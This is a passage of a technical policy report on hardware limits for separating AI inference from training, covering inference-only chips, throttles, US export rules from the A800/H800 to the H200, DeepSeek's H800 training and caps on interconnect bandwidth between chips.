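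The start-up Etched designed its Sohu chip for one family of models, transformers, which includes almost all current language models. This restriction does not by itself rule out training, because frontier developers also train transformers, and training involves the same multiplications as serving. Whether Sohu could train depends on how rigidly the circuit fixes the order of its operations and whether intermediate results can leave the chip.

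### Making a chip that cannot train

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of inference-only manufacturing as medium and estimate one to four years for development. They are less hopeful in their longer discussion, where they expect design and testing to take at least two years. Mass production would take more time, since the chips would have to make up a substantial share of all computing power to matter. They add that the task "may prove extremely difficult or effectively impossible" because the chips would have to remain unsuitable for training even as new methods appear, including methods invented for these chips.

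They are more optimistic about national regulation. Companies usually have fewer resources than states and are more likely to obey the law, and their employees may report violations. Inferentia2 and the Neural Engine support this distinction. A restriction that is inconvenient to bypass could deter an ordinary company, but a state planning to break a treaty could pay engineers for years to remove it.

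One stricter design would make the chip slow to load new weights. A service may keep the same model for weeks, while Llama's training changed the weights every 6.2 seconds. If each load took an hour, the 2.6 million steps of a 10^26-operation training run would take almost 300 years. *Orion* also contains a possible way around this limit. Kumaresan passed adapters, small tables of extra weights that adjust a finished model, to the engine as input data, so they could change without reloading. A user could try to supply all of a model's weights this way, because attention already requires the chip to multiply two changing tables. To prevent this, the designer would have to restrict the size and source of those tables without breaking attention.

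The most extreme version of the hardwired pause would build the weights of one approved model into the circuit. This would close off most of these routes, because nobody could pretrain a new model by rewriting weights that are part of the wiring. But if the chip accepted adapters, users could still fine-tune the approved model (train it further for a particular purpose). Ansari expects the line between training and inference to become less reliable for governance as fine-tuning grows more powerful.

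These restrictions would mainly reduce the buyer's flexibility. Rand welcomed training on Inferentia2 because it gave developers more kinds of machine to choose from, and buyers of an inference-only chip would lose that benefit. The chip would also resell for less, since nobody could buy it for training. Changes in model design could be a much bigger problem. DeepSeek shrank its cache by redesigning attention, and a chip with the older form of attention built in might be unable to run the newer models at all.

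A chip with fixed weights would lose most of its value as soon as customers preferred another model. That loss would be smaller during an international pause because no new frontier models would arrive, though smaller models could still improve. The designs that would cost buyers the least, such as a software lock or a modest memory cap, are also the easiest to get around.

### Hardware throttles

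Another approach keeps the chip general and slows particular kinds of work. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) proposes small circuits that reduce a GPU's performance while it is running. The circuits are meant to restrain AI systems that misbehave, but a permanent throttle could also serve as an inference-only limit if it slowed training but not serving.

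Ma and Forzani simulated Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre GPU, and restricted different parts of its memory system. They focused largely on the L2 cache, which holds recently used data for all the chip's cores (it is unrelated to the KV cache). Shrinking this cache to an eighth of its size cut the speed of the main calculation in prompt reading by up to 80 per cent, but barely changed the one in text generation. Raising the cache's delay to eight times the normal level cut generation speed by 80 per cent and hardly slowed prompt reading.

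The results depend on how many tokens the chip processes together. When it processes the thousands of tokens in a prompt, it reuses cached data heavily and can do other work while it waits. It processes far fewer tokens at once during generation. Ma and Forzani varied the number from 128 to 4,096 and found that which throttle was more effective changed somewhere between 512 and 1,024.

Training, like prompt reading, processes thousands of tokens together. Judging by these inference tests, a throttle that slowed training would slow prompt reading about as much. An operator would then have to accept slow prompt reading or do it on unthrottled chips, which could also be used for training. The throttled chip would be useful mostly for generation, somewhat like the H20, which Nvidia made for China with high memory bandwidth and little computing power.

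A loss of 80 per cent means a task takes five times as long, which a state could offset with five times as many chips. Combining throttles helps less than one might expect because most pairs restrict the same bottleneck, though Ma and Forzani found a few pairs that reinforced each other. An operator might also try to train on small batches of perhaps 128 tokens, so that the work resembles generation, and add up the gradients afterwards. The chip would then have to move weights and gradients through memory far more often, which would cancel some of the speed gained.

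Ma and Forzani argue that software cannot bypass their throttles, because the circuits impose physical limits and have no controls that software can reach. The circuits need fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells, a negligible addition to a GPU. A permanent throttle against training would hurt the buyer almost entirely by slowing prompt processing.

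## The 2022 US export rule and the A800 and H800 chips

A limit based partly on interconnect has been tried on a large scale once. For about thirteen months from October 2022, a US export rule on AI chips for China applied only to chips that could exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then made two chips for China with slower links, the A800 and the H800, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model on H800s. Although the rule was meant to hold back China's military and its AI development rather than to separate inference from training, it shows how a chipmaker and a developer respond when a government restricts a chip's links but not its computing power.

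### The two conditions

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October 2022, and the control on chips took effect two weeks later. A company needed a licence to export a chip to China if the chip met two conditions, and the Bureau would refuse most applications.

The first condition was on computing power. A chip met it if its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, was 4,800 or more. The Bureau gives the examples of 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, which both come to exactly 4,800.

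A chip met the second condition if its "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" to and from other chips was at least 600 gigabytes a second, or about 300 gigabytes a second each way. This rate excluded the chip's connections to its working memory, so memory bandwidth stayed unrestricted. The condition also covered chips that were "programmable to have" such a rate, so Nvidia could not comply by using a software setting that buyers could reverse.

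The Bureau's stated concerns suggest why it considered links as well as computing power. It wanted to keep China from building supercomputers and AI systems for weapons design, surveillance and military planning. When it revised the rule a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) described a typical supercomputer as thousands of cores working in parallel in one place over a high-speed interconnect. It excluded computers joined over the internet across long distances. Frontier training clusters are built like these supercomputers, so a condition on links can identify the chips suited to them. Equally powerful chips that work alone or in small groups, such as graphics cards for games, can still be sold. This would fit the Bureau's description of its approach as "calibrated" and its wish to avoid interfering unduly with trade.

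### How Nvidia complied

The A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992, just over the threshold. The H100 scores about 15,800. Nvidia could have slowed either the arithmetic or the links to get below one of the thresholds, and it chose the links. The A800 and H800 are versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek engineers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), reports that the H800's NVLink connections, which join the chips within a server, run at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The chip's connection to the rest of its server adds about 128, so the total stays below 600. Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for training AI.

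Each H800 in DeepSeek's cluster also had its own card for InfiniBand, a fast network between servers. The card runs at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second in each direction, and the rule did not require Nvidia to slow it down. The table compares these speeds with the traffic from averaging gradients in Scher and Thiergart's Llama example, divided evenly among the 128 chips of a group.

| Per chip, in one direction | Gigabytes a second |
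|---|---|
| H100 links within a server | 450 |
| The 2022 threshold | 300 |
| H800 links within a server | 200 |
| H800 network card | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B gradients | 1 |

The rule slowed NVLink, which is the wrong link to slow for an inference-only limit. NVLink carries tensor parallelism and part of the traffic among experts in both serving and training. Only training averages gradients between groups of chips, and it does this over the network, which the rule left as fast as before.

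Slow links can hurt serving more than training, because a training run can do other work while data travels, but a user has to wait for each token. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast DeepSeek-V3 could generate text if each chip held one expert and processed 32 tokens at a time. Over network links of 50 gigabytes a second, exchanging data between chips would take about 242 microseconds per layer, or 14.8 milliseconds for all 61 layers, which limits each user to 67 tokens a second. With the 900 gigabytes a second each way of Nvidia's later 72-chip rack, the limit would be about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical, but they show that capping each chip's links would slow a service's responses.

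### Training DeepSeek-V3 on H800s

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using 2,048 H800s. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000, and later training took 5,000. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 2.788 million would cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

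Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token. In DeepSeek's own tests, the finished model performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading American models of the time, but was slightly behind Claude on engineering tasks.

DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training because the slower NVLink would have made it inefficient. Instead, it divided the model by depth into 16 stages and spread the experts of each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. Without tensor parallelism, each chip has to hold more data, so the engineers saved memory by recalculating some activations instead of storing them, keeping others in 8-bit form and halving the precision of the optimiser's running averages. They still used tensor parallelism in parts of their serving system.

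DeepSeek also reduced InfiniBand traffic by restricting the router to experts in at most four servers for each token. Without this limit, a token's eight experts in a layer could be in eight different servers, and its activation would have to cross the network eight times. With it, the activation crossed the network once for each server, and NVLink passed it on to the right chips inside. Zhao and colleagues present this as part of fitting the model to the H800, but it saved capacity on InfiniBand, which Nvidia had not slowed. NVLink still had spare capacity. The engineers calculated that each token could have used up to 13 experts with the same communication overhead.

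Even with this restriction, exchanging data among the experts took about as long as the calculations. Doing one after the other would have left the chips waiting about half the time. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs the forward pass of one batch of text with the backward pass of another, so the chips can calculate for one batch while they exchange data for the other. DeepSeek reports that all of the exchanges took place during calculations, though the method requires keeping two copies of the model's weights.

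Moving the data also used some of the chips' computing capacity. DeepSeek reserved 20 of the H800's 132 processing cores for communication and wrote low-level instructions so that these cores would interfere less with the others. The reserved cores forwarded data between InfiniBand and NVLink and added up results from different experts. When generating text for users, DeepSeek let the network cards move the data directly, which left all the cores free.

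DeepSeek's H800 service uses the same kinds of links within and between servers as training does, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. A buyer of H800s could therefore use one kind of cluster for both training and serving.

### What the slower links cost

The best way to measure the loss would be to train the same model on H100s and H800s, but DeepSeek's papers report no such comparison. A rough estimate is possible for Meta's Llama run. Suppose that the eight chips of each server split every layer between them. In each step, a group of 128 chips processes 131,072 tokens, and each of its 16 servers handles about eight of the 126 layers. Tensor parallelism needs four exchanges per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. With eight chips and the usual method of adding up partial results, each chip sends 1.75 times the size of the activations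 in every exchange. An activation is 16,384 numbers of two bytes each, so over one step each chip sends:

4 × 1.75 × (16,384 × 2 bytes) × 131,072 tokens × (126 ÷ 16) layers ≈ 237 gigabytes

The exchanges in each step take 0.53 seconds over the H100's links and 1.18 seconds over the H800's. If the chips did nothing else during the exchanges, the difference would lengthen the 6.2-second step by about 11 per cent. DeepSeek achieved only about 160 of the H800's 200 gigabytes a second. If the H100 fell short by the same proportion, the slowdown would be about 13 per cent. Engineers could reduce it by having the chips calculate during the exchanges.

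The two companies' speeds differ by a similar amount. DeepSeek's cluster processed about 273 billion tokens a day. At six operations per active weight per token, that is about 340 trillion useful operations a second for each H800. The same calculation for Meta's run gives about 400 trillion per H100, so the H800s were about 15 per cent slower. This probably understates the H800's disadvantage, because DeepSeek did most of its multiplications in 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast in theory. DeepSeek also trained a mixture-of-experts model on 2,048 chips, while Meta trained a conventional model on some 16,000, and both differences affect the speed.

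DeepSeek's visible overheads suggest an upper limit on the capacity lost to the slower NVLink. The 20 reserved cores were 15 per cent of those on each chip. The chips also stood idle for about 2.1 seconds of a 19.9-second step while the first and last batches passed through the pipeline stages. Together these overheads took about 24 per cent of the cluster's capacity. An H100 cluster with the same network would have some of both, so the slower NVLink can account for only part of this loss.

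These estimates leave out the engineers' time, which may have been a large expense. Measured in chips alone, a loss of 10 to 25 per cent is small for a state or a large company, which could make it up by buying at most a third more. But Scher and Thiergart want an interconnect limit to slow training about a hundredfold.

The number of chips limited DeepSeek more than the links between them did. Zhao and colleagues write that the network's design could in theory have connected 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the cluster to just over 2,000. At the speed of the V3 run, 2,048 H800s would need about four and a half years to reach 10^26 operations. If each chip worked as efficiently, 16,384 would need about seven months, not much longer than the half-year Meta's H100s would need.

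### The rule of October 2023

In October 2023 the Bureau replaced the two conditions. It explained that some chips outside the rule "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled chips. The Bureau did not name any products in its explanation, but the description fits the A800 and H800.

The new main criterion was total processing performance, a more precisely defined version of the old measure of computing power. The threshold remained 4,800, but slow links no longer exempted a chip that reached it. The A800 and H800 have the same computing power as the A100 and H100, so they now needed a licence too.

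The Bureau also wanted to simplify the rule. Companies had complained that they could not tell how to calculate the transfer rate, and one commenter pointed out that some programmable chips have no fixed communication speed. In reply to one comment, the Bureau said that it kept the transfer rate, but the rule removes the paragraphs that contained it. An interconnect limit in a treaty would raise the same problem, since the parties would have to agree which connections count and whether to measure the theoretical maximum speed or the speed in use.

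If the rule had only limited computing power, buyers could also have linked a larger number of smaller chips, each below 4,800, into an equally powerful cluster. The Bureau therefore added a measure of performance density, a chip's processing performance relative to its area, to cover small chips that are very powerful for their size. It also created a lower tier for chips that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. Exporters could send these to China without a full licence if they notified the Bureau first.

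The new criteria did not distinguish between training and serving. Both need computing power, and a chip over the threshold needed a licence even if the buyer only wanted to run finished models. Memory bandwidth was still unrestricted, which allowed Nvidia to design the H20 for the Chinese market.

The first rule failed only partly because of its interconnect condition. The Bureau noted that Chinese companies had also bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and used data centres abroad. The revised rule also could not recall chips already delivered. DeepSeek described the H800 cluster when it published V3 in December 2024, more than a year after the revision took effect.

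### Why a stricter limit could work differently

The 2022 rule put its threshold far above the speed that training needs for exchanging gradients. DeepSeek's layout shows by how much. One full set of the model's experts took up 1,024 chips (16 stages of 64), so the cluster of 2,048 held two sets. At four bytes per weight, each set of chips would send gradients at the following rate:

(671 × 10^9 weights × 4 bytes) ÷ 19.9 s ≈ 135 gigabytes a second

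This is about 0.13 gigabytes a second for each of the 1,024 chips. Each chip's network card could carry 50 gigabytes a second, almost 400 times as much. The rule did not affect the card and only halved the speed of NVLink, which was even faster. It also did not limit the number of chips in a cluster, so a buyer could offset any loss of speed by using more chips.

A manufacturer also has every reason to make the best product that a threshold allows, so if the threshold permits a chip that still trains well, the manufacturer will make one. The 2022 rule permitted such a chip, the H800. Nvidia kept its full speed in the arithmetic that AI uses and cut its link speed only as much as the rule required.

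The episode is much less informative about a limit strict enough to stop the exchange of gradients. Even one H800's NVLink is 1.6 million times faster than the megabit a second that Scher and Thiergart would allow a whole pod. DeepSeek's methods would not work at that speed. They hid the time spent on communication by overlapping it with calculation, which works only while communication takes no longer than calculation. In DeepSeek's training run, the two already took about the same time. With a network ten times slower, the same model in the same layout would have taken nearly ten times as long to train. Under a strict limit, a developer would have to change the training method so that the chips exchanged far less data.

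## Chips with much memory bandwidth and little computing power, from the H20 on

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with the October 2023 export rule. It has far less computing power than the H100 but slightly faster memory, so it suits generating text much better than training models. US policy on selling such chips to China has changed direction several times since, partly because people disagree about whether it is safe to sell a rival a chip that is mainly good for serving.

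### Memory reads and arithmetic

Generating a token takes two operations for each active weight that the chip reads from memory, or one operation per byte with 16-bit weights. An H100 can perform about 290 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so most of its arithmetic circuits sit idle. Operators reduce this waste by generating text for many users at once, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. At about 290 users, the reading and the arithmetic take equally long.

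The last row of the table gives this break-even number for three chips. Somala's *Ban the H20* gives the memory figures for the H100 and H20, and Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives those for the H200, which has the same computing power as the H100. The H20's computing power is a rough figure, based on an estimate in Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that the chip is one-sixth as powerful as the H200.

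| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | 990 | about 165 | 990 |
| Users at which arithmetic takes as long as reading | 290 | about 40 | 205 |

Suppose one chip serves Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, so the weights take up 70 gigabytes. For each token, reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds on an H100 and 17.5 on an H20, while the arithmetic takes less than half a millisecond on either. A single user would get at most 48 tokens a second from the H100 and 57 from the H20.

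The H20 also has more room for KV caches. Alongside the model's weights, it can hold 19 conversations of 4,096 tokens each, while the H100 can hold only seven. With its memory full, the H20 could generate about 800 tokens a second in total and the H100 about 300. This advantage largely disappears in a server with eight chips, where either type has room for more than 400 conversations and the H20's limited computing power becomes the bottleneck. Smaller caches have a similar effect. Somala notes that DeepSeek's attention design shrank the cache by over 90 per cent, so the speed of short and medium conversations depends more on computing power than it used to.

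The H20 processes prompts more slowly than the H100. At full speed, an H20 would take 1.7 seconds to process a 4,096-token prompt for this model, while an H100 would take 0.3 seconds.

In Llama's training, even a single passage of text had 8,192 tokens, far above the break-even number of either chip. Arithmetic capacity therefore limits training speed, and an H20 would train about six times more slowly than an H100. According to Somala, chips typically use about 10 per cent of their arithmetic capacity when generating text and 30 to 50 per cent when training. The H20 has about 17 per cent of the H100's capacity, which is more than generation typically uses but less than training does, so the cut hurts training more.

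The H20 is still not an inference-only chip, because a buyer can make up for a sixfold slowdown with six times as many chips. About 98,000 H20s could match Meta's Llama cluster if they ran at the same fraction of their peak speed. According to Somala, SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, and most of them probably went to China.

A designer could cut the computing power further, but this would also make the chip worse at serving. To slow training a hundredfold, as Scher and Thiergart want, the chip could have at most a hundredth of the H100's computing power. It would need 29 seconds to read the 4,096-token prompt. It could generate text for only two or three users at a time before computing power became the bottleneck, however fast its memory was. Operators could spread each prompt over many such chips, but that would raise the cost of serving about as much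 as the cost of training.

### From the H20 to controls on memory

The H20 has a TPP of about 2,600 by the estimate above, well under the 2023 rule's threshold of 4,800. Nvidia did not have to slow the chip's links as it had slowed the H800's.

In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended export controls to certain high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that manufacturers package with AI processors. The Bureau explained that advanced AI models need HBM's capacity and bandwidth. The wider rule was also meant to hinder China's efforts to build a chip industry independent of foreign suppliers. Exporters had to comply with the HBM controls from 31 December.

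These controls made it harder for Chinese chipmakers to get HBM for their own processors, but Chinese companies could still buy 96 gigabytes of it in every H20. Somala reports that ByteDance and Tencent increased their H20 orders after DeepSeek's model releases.

In April 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 that specified memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth. This was nearly the opposite of an inference-only limit, because high memory bandwidth makes the chip good at serving. The government reversed the decision later that year.

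### The H200 and the rule of January 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 and AMD its comparable MI325X to China in return for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, JD Supra reports. The H200 is a full training chip, unlike the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. The Bureau would now consider applications case by case, rather than refuse them by default, if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The TPP limit is more than four times the 2023 threshold. Introl gives the MI325X, the faster of the two chips, a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes a second, just under both limits. The limits exclude Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell.

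A treaty could use the rule's definition of memory bandwidth, which covers all traffic between the processor and working memory, wherever the memory is, unless that traffic already counts as interconnect bandwidth. A manufacturer therefore can't escape both measures by moving memory off the chip's package and calling the connection something else. Exporters must also state the interconnect bandwidth, but the rule doesn't cap it.

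An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment before export to confirm these figures. The US government still refuses by default to let chips be sent directly from other countries. Nvidia's manufacturer is in Taiwan, so the H200s have to pass through the United States first. Tang and Tran explain that the government collects its 25 per cent there as a tariff.

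The rule also limits how much computing power a company may export to China. For each type of chip, the total may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers. Buyers must screen their customers, and military users may not have access to the chips, even remotely. Companies that rent out the chips must also promise not to transfer model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission, which implies that some buyers are expected to use the chips for training.

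### Exports since then

Few chips have been delivered compared with what the rule allows. Tang and Tran cite some researchers' estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories would make in 2026. In July a US official told Congress that exports had been minimal. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) likewise described deliveries as negligible, even though more buyers had licences.

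By then the Chinese government was also restricting the trade. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences came in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company was understood to have US permission for up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the previous quarter but was no longer shipping them. It gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, and that several Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected no change in US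 policy and that the H200 remained the most advanced chip Nvidia could sell to China, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*.

Chinese companies have other ways to obtain computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted such renting with a rule that requires a licence to export chips for any data centre, in any country, that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts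 this limit at about 750 H100s or H200s.

The new threshold limits only computing power. About 4,500 H20s would also stay under 12 million TPP, and together they could read memory five times as fast as 750 H200s, so a foreign data centre that mainly generated text for Chinese customers could do much more under the same threshold by choosing chips like the H20.

### The dispute over selling inference-grade chips

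Somala, who has worked for the House committee on China, argues that the controls are wrong to target pretraining. Reasoning models now improve their answers by generating more text, and developers can train the next model on the best of it. AI agents need inference for as long as they work, and AI systems that do research would need a lot of it to plan and analyse experiments. On this view, the H20 gives China exactly what it needs to catch up. Somala also points out that inference chips stay useful for longer than training chips, so any sold before a ban will matter for years.

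Some of Somala's evidence is weaker than the main argument. He calculates that China could run twice as much inference as the United States with a fifteenth of the hardware, if its models were 30 times more efficient. But DeepSeek has published its methods, so American companies can adopt them too. Somala also acknowledges that automated research would need training hardware for its experiments, and each H20 adds little training capacity. His production figures are more persuasive. Huawei planned to make 400,000 of its two main AI chips in 2025, less than half the number of H20s that Nvidia made in 2024, so a ban would have removed a large part of China's supply.

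Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that restrictions help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). In the same article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagrees and wants the United States to sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* reports. The idea is that Chinese developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips will keep buying them.

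So far there is little sign of this dependence. According to Tang and Tran, Beijing has approved some imports only if the buyer also buys Chinese chips, reportedly in a ratio of 70 to 30. They think the H200 is more likely to tide Chinese companies over until domestic production grows. The chips held in Hong Kong support this view, though a government could also be holding them back to gain leverage in trade talks.

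Defenders also say that the permitted chips leave China behind the frontier. The hardware is behind, since the H200 is two generations older than Nvidia's Rubin chips and the US government never agreed to Blackwell sales, as The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes. But frontier-scale training is still possible. At the efficiency of Meta's Llama run, the 10,000 H200s that a single Chinese company received could perform 10^26 operations in less than ten months. The defence is stronger for the H20, because it would take about 60,000 of those chips to match that. It also conflicts somewhat with the hope that Chinese developers will come to depend on Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia would have to sell a great many for that to happen.

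### How the purpose of a limit changes the answer

Both sides of this dispute want the United States to stay ahead of China, so anything that makes Chinese AI more useful can count against a sale, including chips that only run existing models for businesses or the army. Parties to a treaty that paused frontier training would instead want each other to stop making more capable models, and could accept that both continue to serve the ones they have. Under such a treaty, even a large supply of true inference-only chips would be largely harmless.

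Such a chip would be harmless only if serving could not produce more capable models. Reinforcement learning consists mostly of inference, so a treaty meant to stop all growth in AI abilities would have to limit the total amount of inference hardware as well as its type. The same is true if the parties fear automated research or the misuse of existing models. Tang and Tran criticise the US government for never settling whether it wants to cap China's abilities, slow their growth or merely influence the conditions in which they develop. Negotiators would have to answer the same kind of question before choosing a chip threshold.

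The parties would also need to want the permitted chips. The Chinese government has limited its companies' purchases of chips that the United States was willing to sell, because it does not want to depend on American suppliers. If a treaty phased out general-purpose chips and only one side could make the inference-only replacements, the other might refuse them for the same reason.

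## Restricting how many chips can be linked, and how fast

A buyer of H20s or H800s can make up for the weaker chips by connecting more of them. A limit on how many chips can exchange data at high speed would take away that option without reducing the chips' computing power or memory. Manufacturers could build such a limit into the chips, a regulator could enforce it with cryptographic keys, or engineers could add it to the network of an existing data centre.

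### Fixed sets

O'Gara and colleagues credit the idea of a fixed set of chips to a January 2024 study by Kulp and others at RAND, an American research organisation. The manufacturer chooses which chips belong to the set, and a protected component in the pod confirms their identities. The chips stop working if they detect altered firmware or an additional chip.

The limit stays with the hardware after it is sold, so it suits exports, where the seller may never see the buyer's data centre. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that governments could sell network-limited chips to states that they would not sell ordinary chips to. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets of chips among the conditions that the US government could attach to chip sales.

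Some chips in any large cluster fail, and a pod with a fixed set of chips can't accept a replacement that wasn't included from the start. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether anyone can update the set securely. Until someone finds a way, the manufacturer would have to include spare chips in each pod, or the operator would have to accept that pods shrink as chips fail.

### Adjustable caps

An adjustable cap lets a regulator change which chips may connect to each other. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a protocol that could do this using a small security processor attached to each accelerator.

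1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each security processor asks an outside authority for permission to send to the devices on its list. The authority returns a certificate and the devices' public keys, and can add a limit on bandwidth or time.
3. Each sender creates a random key for the session, encrypts it with the public keys of the approved recipients and sends it to them.
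4. The recipients check the approval and use the session key to decrypt the data that follows.

A chip outside the list might still receive the signals but could not read them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. For all the NVLink traffic of an H100, the cost as a share of the chip's 8-bit computing power would be:

(900 × 10^9 bytes a second × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10^15 operations a second) ≈ 3 per cent

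Dedicated circuits could do this work instead. The H100 already has such circuits for its connection to the rest of the server, but O'Gara and colleagues note that NVLink would probably need its own.

Replacing a broken chip is simple under this design, because the authority only has to approve the new chip's identity. The authority can also raise the cap, which is a problem if rival states don't all trust it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that any change could require signatures from several governors, so that no party could make it alone.

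O'Gara and colleagues describe the cap as a maximum number of partners for each chip, but such a cap does not by itself limit the size of a cluster. In one common way of averaging gradients, the participants form a ring and each passes its running totals only to the next. A chip in a pod of 128 already has 127 partners. With a cap of 129, each chip could also connect to one chip in the pod before its own and one in the pod after, so the ring could include any number of pods. The authority therefore needs the whole map of connections, which the declaration in the first step provides. No single switch or network card can supply this map, because each detects only the devices directly connected to it.

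The time needed to introduce such a cap depends on where engineers implement it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using firmware, the low-level code on a chip, to restrict each chip to a list of approved partners and to require authorisation for a larger network. Existing chips could receive this as an update, though the paper cautions that firmware measures will not be perfectly secure. Building the security processor into new accelerators would be more secure but take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that, from the time a manufacturer starts work, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development. They consider a replacement network card a promising compromise because other companies could make it and fit it to existing machines.

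### Retrofitted pod limits

Scher and Thiergart would put the limit in the network equipment, using a physical switch that sets a pod's outside connection to either about 1 megabit a second or full speed. Inspectors or cameras could see the switch's position. They rate this design as highly feasible and expect it to take less than two years to develop. Unplugging the fast cables would work in the meantime. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo, another group working on verification, has prototyped bandwidth limits for individual server trays using programmable network cards.

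An operator could replace a broken chip with any other of the same type, because the chips are unmodified. The operator could remove the limit just as easily, by flipping the switch or installing new cables.

| | Fixed set | Adjustable cap | Retrofitted pod limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the limit | Chips | Chips or network cards | Network equipment |
| Who enforces it | Manufacturer | Regulator or several governments | Inspectors |
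| Replacing a broken chip | No established method | Authority approves the new identity | Operator swaps the chip |
| Lifting the limit | Defeat the chips' protection or buy new pods | Authority approves a higher cap | Turn the switch or change the cables |

All three designs have to cover every route out of the pod. If a design restricted only NVLink, an operator could still send data to other chips through the server's CPU, though more slowly. Sarbakysh and Moskvin monitored only the main network connection and the links inside each server, and they acknowledge that a complete system would also monitor every network card and the separate networks that administrators use to manage machines. Scher and Thiergart also suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage to block hidden radio links, because even a 5G phone connection might be fast enough for distributed training.

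### Choosing the speed limit

The limit has to be higher than serving needs and much lower than training needs. Scher and Thiergart started from the 131 gigabytes a second that each pod would use to exchange Llama's gradients. They then assumed that a violator would use low-communication training, compressing the gradients a hundredfold and exchanging them a hundred times less often:

131 gigabytes a second ÷ 10,000 ≈ 13.1 megabytes a second

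They wanted to slow even this kind of training about a hundredfold, which would mean limiting bandwidth to 131 kilobytes a second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes, or 1 megabit, a second in each direction. Llama's token traffic of 85 kilobytes a second fits only narrowly under that limit. They offer the figure as an illustration and say that a real limit would require extensive discussion with AI developers.

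The limit works out to about 1 kilobyte a second for each of the pod's 128 chips. The 2022 export rule left each H800 with an NVLink speed of 400 gigabytes a second counting both directions, which is about 200 million times as fast in each direction. It also left each H800 with a network card about 50 million times as fast as the limit.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest an alarm threshold of 1 to 10 megabits a second and a hard ceiling of 1 megabyte (8 megabits) a second. But they estimate that the tokens entering and leaving a 72-chip unit serving DeepSeek-R1 amount to 1.4 megabytes a second, which is above their ceiling and about 11 times Scher and Thiergart's limit. In the text tests, their prototype's traffic stayed far below the ceiling because it had only four GPUs.

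Raising the limit to allow the newer unit would remove most of the protection. The table compares possible limits with the 13.1 megabytes a second that low-communication training of Llama would need. DeepSeek-R1 would need 13.4 megabytes a second under the same assumptions.

| Limit per pod, each way | Slowdown of low-communication training | Time to load Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| 125 kilobytes a second | 105 times | 75 days |
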